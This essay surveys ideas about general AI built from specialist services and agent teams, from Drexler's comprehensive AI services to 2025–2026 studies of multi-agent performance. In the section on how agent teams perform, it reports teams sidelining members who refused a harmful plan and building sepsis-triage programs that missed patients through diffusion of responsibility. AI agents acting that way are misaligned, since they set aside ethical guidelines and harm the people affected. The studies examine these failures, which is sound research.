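Drexler developed the best-known version of this idea, which he calls comprehensive AI services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Drexler argues that human organisations already work like this, since a chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers and doesn't expect any of them to do everything. In his slides on *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he writes that the word "comprehensive" has the same role as "general" in AGI.

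He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. To find the right service for a task, a system could represent both as lists of numbers, called vectors, and measure how closely they match. For vectors of length 1, a common measure is the cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

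similarity = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃

Suppose the three numbers stand for selling, law and staffing. The sales agent is at (1, 0, 0) and the legal agent at (0, 1, 0). A buyer's question about German contract law might be at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its similarity is 0.6 with the sales agent and 0.8 with the legal agent, so the system sends it to the legal agent. A request to schedule a hospital's nurses, at (0, 0, 1), has a similarity of 0 with both, so it falls in a gap between the tiles.

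Real systems use vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, and Drexler cites a method that can search more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. Finding the closest service is therefore fast, but that service may still be unable to do the task.

Drexler proposes to fill gaps in a collection of services with a service that develops new ones. Handling a new kind of task would be slower and more expensive the first time, because this service would have to gather data and train or assemble a new system. The ability to fill gaps makes the whole collection general. Adding a sales agent to a fixed set of a thousand services would add one more skill without making the set general.

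AI is already making it easier to develop services. One engineer built the first version of Anthropic's buying agent in a few weeks, because Claude could already hold a conversation and use tools. In Drexler's model, an AI system would do the engineer's work too. The sales agent is one service such a system would produce, but it can't produce others itself.

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), agrees with Drexler that AI services may replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a superhuman AGI. But he doubts that separate services could compete with a unified agent for long. Many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. People also use many of the same mental abilities for different tasks, so it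 may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system.

Language models support Ngo's point about shared abilities, because one base model can now translate, write software and answer legal questions. Drexler had written that it was hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean across the full range of human knowledge. His picture still describes how companies use these models, since they sell them as many separate products, although the same model often provides most of the abilities in all of them.

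### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI by itself. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

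They expect such groups to form for economic reasons, because a leading general model is too expensive for many routine tasks. A harness that makes an agent better in one domain can also make it worse in others, which creates more specialists. Standard protocols let agents from different companies find each other and exchange work. A patchwork could therefore emerge without anyone intending or even noticing it. A better method of assigning tasks might also make an existing network much more capable very quickly.

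The economic argument works better for common tasks than for rare ones. Suppose a general agent does a task for $1. A specialist does it for 10 cents, finding the specialist costs 2 cents, and 5% of tasks go wrong and need the general agent. The average cost with the specialist is $0.10 + $0.02 + 0.05 × $1, or $0.17. If the specialist costs $5,000 to build, the savings cover that cost after about 6,000 tasks. Nobody would build it for a task that arises ten times a year. Rare and unforeseen tasks, which matter most to a claim of generality, would therefore still go to the general agent or to people.

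Tomašev and colleagues would still count a patchwork that includes people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. In most companies with a sales agent, people set the objectives and the agent does a narrow task, so these companies aren't patchwork AGIs, even if they are very capable.

### What a set of specialists needs

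Sending each task to the right specialist agent gets harder as the number of agents grows, especially if some have similar jobs. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied a related problem, in which one agent chooses from a library of skills. Its choices got worse once the library passed a certain size, and similar skills caused more trouble than size alone. Choosing in stages helped, for example by first identifying a question as one about contracts and then choosing among the contract skills. A single agent with such a library could also approximate a team's performance while processing much less text, so a company may not need separate agents at all.

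The specialists also need shared memory. If a buyer tells the sales agent that patient records must stay in Germany, the agent that sets up the account needs that information too. A single agent can access the whole conversation, but agents in a team usually pass on summaries, which can omit something important. Errors also accumulate. If five specialists work in sequence and each succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 77% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and nobody checks their work. If a checker fixes four out of five errors at each stage, the figure rises to about 95%.

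Finally, a group of specialist agents needs a way to handle tasks that none of them was assigned. Suppose a sales agent recommends a plan, a pricing agent approves a discount and a legal agent drafts the contract. All three may do their jobs correctly, but if none was assigned to check compatibility, a hospital could still buy software that doesn't work with its database. To prevent this, a coordinator has to notice the missing task, decide whether it matters and find a way to get it done. Ngo argues that combining services for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. If he is right, a group of specialists may be general only because it has a general coordinator.

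### How agent teams perform

Teams of agents can do much better or much worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budget for each. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Teams whose members worked independently multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work.

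Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that small models also consistently failed to benefit from working in groups. These results are evidence against the ideas that enough weak agents will add up to a strong one and that strong agents always do better in teams. But Kim and colleagues gave every team the same budget as a single agent, and a business can spend more on a team. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came from a large number of agents working together and is impressive evidence of what a team can do in one field.

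Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 consulting and software tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. The teams did better at the business goals but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely. In the consulting tasks, when some members refused to help with a harmful plan, the others stopped emailing them and continued. Refusals by single agents explained only about 22% of the ethical gap between teams and single agents for the main model, Claude Opus 4.1.

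*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

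Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coding agents. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about five with Opus 4.1, and one with Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

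The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the average gap across the five models shrank from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

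Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. These results show that a group can neglect a task that every member could do, but not that teams are less able than single agents, since a program that treats fewer patients also costs less.

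Coordination is harder still when agents work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in 77 scenarios in which several users had to share a resource. Either one coordinator served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the other agents. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of the best possible outcome.

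| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| Software updates awaiting tests before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Knowing the order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter instructions on booking urgent patients |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

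Individual agents often did less work in larger teams. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but across four models the request was in its context at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time.

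Better communication wouldn't prevent every failure. In some clinic scenarios, information about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients the team failed to book in time in these scenarios, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts. With the strongest instructions, however, the clinic team succeeded 95.3% of the time and beat the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that a single model could do, so the failures came from coordination rather than a lack of skill. A patchwork of agents from different companies would face similar difficulties, and might have no lead agent or common instructions.

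Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may coordinate better than people because they can be copies of one model. But copies may all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that some groups of nine agents used a shared resource better when each agent received a different number. With the model Sol, this raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number lowered the average to 5.12. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but not Haiku, which always made the same choice. A group of identical agents may therefore need a way to divide the work, even when each agent is capable.

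### Testing whether a group is general

Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by looking for a group of agents that regularly solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental abilities. Testers could give the group jobs that outsiders chose from many trades, and count a job as a failure if people had to coordinate or repair the work. They would also give the same jobs to each member alone and to one general agent with the whole group's tools and computing budget. If the general agent did as well as the group, dividing the work among specialists would not have made the system more capable, though it might still save money.

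Testers can measure the sales agent's contribution separately by replacing it with its base model in a plain harness and running the same jobs again. Suppose the best single agent completes 90 of 200 jobs and the original group completes 130. If the group still completes 129 after the replacement, the sales agent's special preparation contributed almost nothing to the group's generality. If the group completes only 110, and the lost jobs come from many trades and not just from selling, the sales agent is a useful part of a more general system.
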